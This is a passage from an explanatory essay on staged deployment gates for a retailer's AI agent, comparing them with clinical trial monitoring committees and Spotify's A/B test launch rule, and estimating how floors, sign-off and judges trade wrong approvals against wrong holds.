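Trial sponsors do not normally see the interim results by treatment group, so people who want the trial to succeed can't argue about them. Deployment gates usually lack this protection. The retailer's auditors could add it by sending their count only to the judges and the fraud team until both have recorded their decisions.

The agent's team still has useful knowledge, and the FDA acknowledges that a committee cut off from the people running the trial may be badly informed. Many committees therefore first hold an open session with the sponsor to discuss matters such as recruitment and data quality, then a closed session to discuss the results. The agent's team could similarly explain the design and answer questions before the judges see the audit.

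Judges could also meet before there are any results. According to Grant and colleagues, experienced committee members value an early meeting to agree how they will work. One suggestion is to discuss how the committee would respond to hypothetical results. The retailer's judges could discuss an agent that meets its floor but doubles the number of complaints, and write down what further evidence they would want.

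The medical system's long record shows that the parts can work together, but not how well they work overall or how many wrong decisions they prevent. Snowdon, Elbourne and colleagues (2015), in *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, note that researchers seldom study data monitoring committees because the committees discuss interim results in confidence. The DAMOCLES Study Group (2005), in *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees*, found wide variation in how the committees were organised. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* examines a small sample of real charters and reports that little is known about how trials apply the guidance.

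### Spotify's launch rule

Like Airbnb, Spotify tests product changes on some of its users first. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* sets out the rule its testing system uses to recommend a launch. The change must meet four conditions:

- At least one of the measures it was meant to improve gets significantly better.
- The test shows that no "guardrail" measure has worsened by more than a set margin.
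- No measure is significantly worse.
- No check suggests that the experiment itself was faulty.

For example, a change meant to increase music listening might have podcast listening as its guardrail and app crashes as another measure that must not get worse. If music listening stays the same, even perfect results on the other two measures can't justify a launch.

The rule is structured like a hybrid gate, but a measured benefit replaces the judge's approval. That works for Spotify because it is mainly deciding whether a change makes the product better. The retailer's judges must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they can't determine that from an improvement in the service's speed.

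Spotify also uses two burdens of proof: the team has to show that a change does no serious harm to a guardrail, while the change passes on other measures unless there is evidence of harm. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that the second, weaker test is easier to use because nobody has to choose a margin for it. The retailer could likewise set a few strict floors for its most serious harms and use a simple check for clear deterioration in everything else.

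Wrong holds accumulate as a team adds guardrails, just as they do with floors. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail, and the results are independent, it has a 33% chance of passing all five and less than an 11% chance of passing all ten. In a simulation by Schultzberg and colleagues, changes passed all five guardrails about 77% of the time when the measures were almost perfectly correlated. A near-duplicate of an existing floor therefore adds few wrong holds, but it also catches few new dangers.

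Schultzberg and colleagues recommend larger experiments. To keep an 80% chance of approving a good change with ten guardrails and one success measure, each test needs about a 98% chance of passing that change. With the usual 5% limit on false passes, that takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as an 80% chance per test would. The limit on false passes for each guardrail can stay the same, because a harmful change still has to pass all of them. A retailer that adds floors should likewise plan longer tests instead of loosening each floor to offset the extra failures.

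Some teams leave out a guardrail because testing it would take too many users, and then consider the measure anyway when deciding whether to launch. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that this only makes the risks harder to manage. In a deployment gate, a measure that could have been a floor would become an indicator with no agreed limit.

Spotify may apply its rule less strictly than the published wording suggests. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) calls it "a judgment call" whether to roll back a change when its main result is good but a guardrail is bad. On that reading, the guardrails are closer to indicators, like Airbnb's. The article first attributes the 42% to guardrails but later includes changes that simply failed to improve their target, so the figure doesn't measure how often guardrails stop a launch.

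### The case against a full hybrid

Delay is the most obvious drawback, and it grows with the number of gates. A safe expansion has about an 84% chance of getting past the floors, the pressured judge and the fraud team without a waiver. A safe system that needs ten such approvals has only a 17% chance of getting them all without a wrong hold, compared with 35% with floors alone and 82% with the judge alone. Careful staging can therefore give developers a reason to release in fewer, larger steps, which makes each wrong go decision more harmful.

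Paperwork also grows as development gets faster. Rydberg gives the example of a team that used to release 10 features a quarter and now releases 40 with AI's help. If half of the features make the product worse, the number of bad ones rises from 5 to 20. This is a reason to check more, but at 30 hours of staff time per gate, full reviews of all 40 features would take 1,200 hours a quarter, more than two full-time jobs. People with that much paperwork will soon start copying old rationales.

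Involving many people can also make it unclear who is responsible. After a bad expansion, the auditors can say they only counted unauthorised changes, the fraud team can say it only tested for fraud, and the head of operations can say everyone else had agreed. Clinical trials partly avoid this by leaving the final decision with the sponsor. The retailer can do the same by naming one person responsible for each go decision, even though several others can block it.

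The delay and meetings that a full gate requires are hardest to justify for small expansions that the retailer can reverse within minutes. Suppose it wants to try a clearer confirmation message on 1% of customers. A wrong go decision might confuse a few dozen people for an hour, while a full gate could delay a useful improvement by two weeks. If the judges had to meet about the message, they would also learn that most meetings don't matter.

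These objections don't count much against a full gate before a large or irreversible expansion. A two-week delay does little harm compared with giving thieves access to thousands of accounts. The objections mainly show that a company should not use the same gate for everything.

### Matching the gate to the stakes

The 100 expansions show roughly when each part is worth having. With no gate, there are 20 wrong goes and no wrong holds. The table adds one part at a time.

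| Part added | Wrong goes prevented | Extra wrong holds | Worthwhile if a wrong go is at least this many times as harmful as a wrong hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 14 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Sign-off | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Pressured judge | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

These figures leave out staff time. Including it would raise all three thresholds, particularly those for sign-off and judgement. The figures also assume that the floors stop 70% of unsafe expansions. If the system is new and nobody knows which harms to list, the floors will stop fewer and judgement will matter more. A judge under pressure adds little value, which at high stakes is a reason to protect the judge from pressure rather than remove the role.

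A rollback trigger can justify dropping other parts of the gate. Suppose a wrong go would be 20 times as harmful as a wrong hold. A trigger that prevents nine tenths of the harm from a wrong go would make it only twice as harmful. That is enough to justify the floors and the sign-off, but not the pressured judge. This applies only if the retailer has tested the trigger.

| Expansion | Example at the retailer | What to keep | What to drop |
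|---|---|---|---|
| Small and quickly reversible | A new confirmation message for 1% of customers | Automatic floors, a tested trigger, rules for changing the floors | The judges' meeting, sign-off beforehand, waivers |
| Large but reversible | From 2,000 to 12,000 tasks a day | Every part | Little, though the fraud team can work during the audit |
| Hard to reverse | Permission to delete customers' accounts and records | Every part, with the strictest floors | Waivers, unless waiting could do similar harm |

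Small expansions don't need waivers, because a hold does so little harm that the team can fix the problem and try again. The rules for changing floors should stay even at the lowest stakes, because the team then relies mostly on the floors, and the rules take almost no effort until someone wants to change a floor.

Clinical researchers make similar distinctions. The FDA strongly recommends a monitoring committee when patients risk death or serious illness, but says a committee may be of little value in a short trial that will finish before the committee can act. For short trials that still need close monitoring, the FDA suggests measures such as planned pauses before increasing the dose. Grant and colleagues add that a committee may be unnecessary if no result, however extreme, would change the trial. A company could apply the same test to a judges' meeting. If nothing the judges might learn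 would lead them to hold the expansion, the company should either cancel the meeting or get them better evidence.

One judged go can also cover a planned series of small steps. The judges might approve an increase from 2,000 to 12,000 tasks a day in five steps, each going ahead automatically if the agent meets its floors and no trigger has gone off. With the earlier figures, a safe agent has a 55% chance of completing the series without a wrong hold, compared with 41% if the judge and the fraud team have to approve every step. Approving the series at once is reasonable only if nothing but the volume changes. A new permission, a new group of customers or a new version of the agent should end the series and return the decision to the judges.

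The lighter gates can also let standards slide, because teams will want to describe their expansions as small. The retailer should therefore classify expansions by facts anyone can check, such as volume, permissions and rollback time. It also needs a limit on total growth since the last full gate. If any increase of up to 25% counted as small, ten in a row could take the agent from 2,000 tasks a day to more than 18,000 without the judges meeting.
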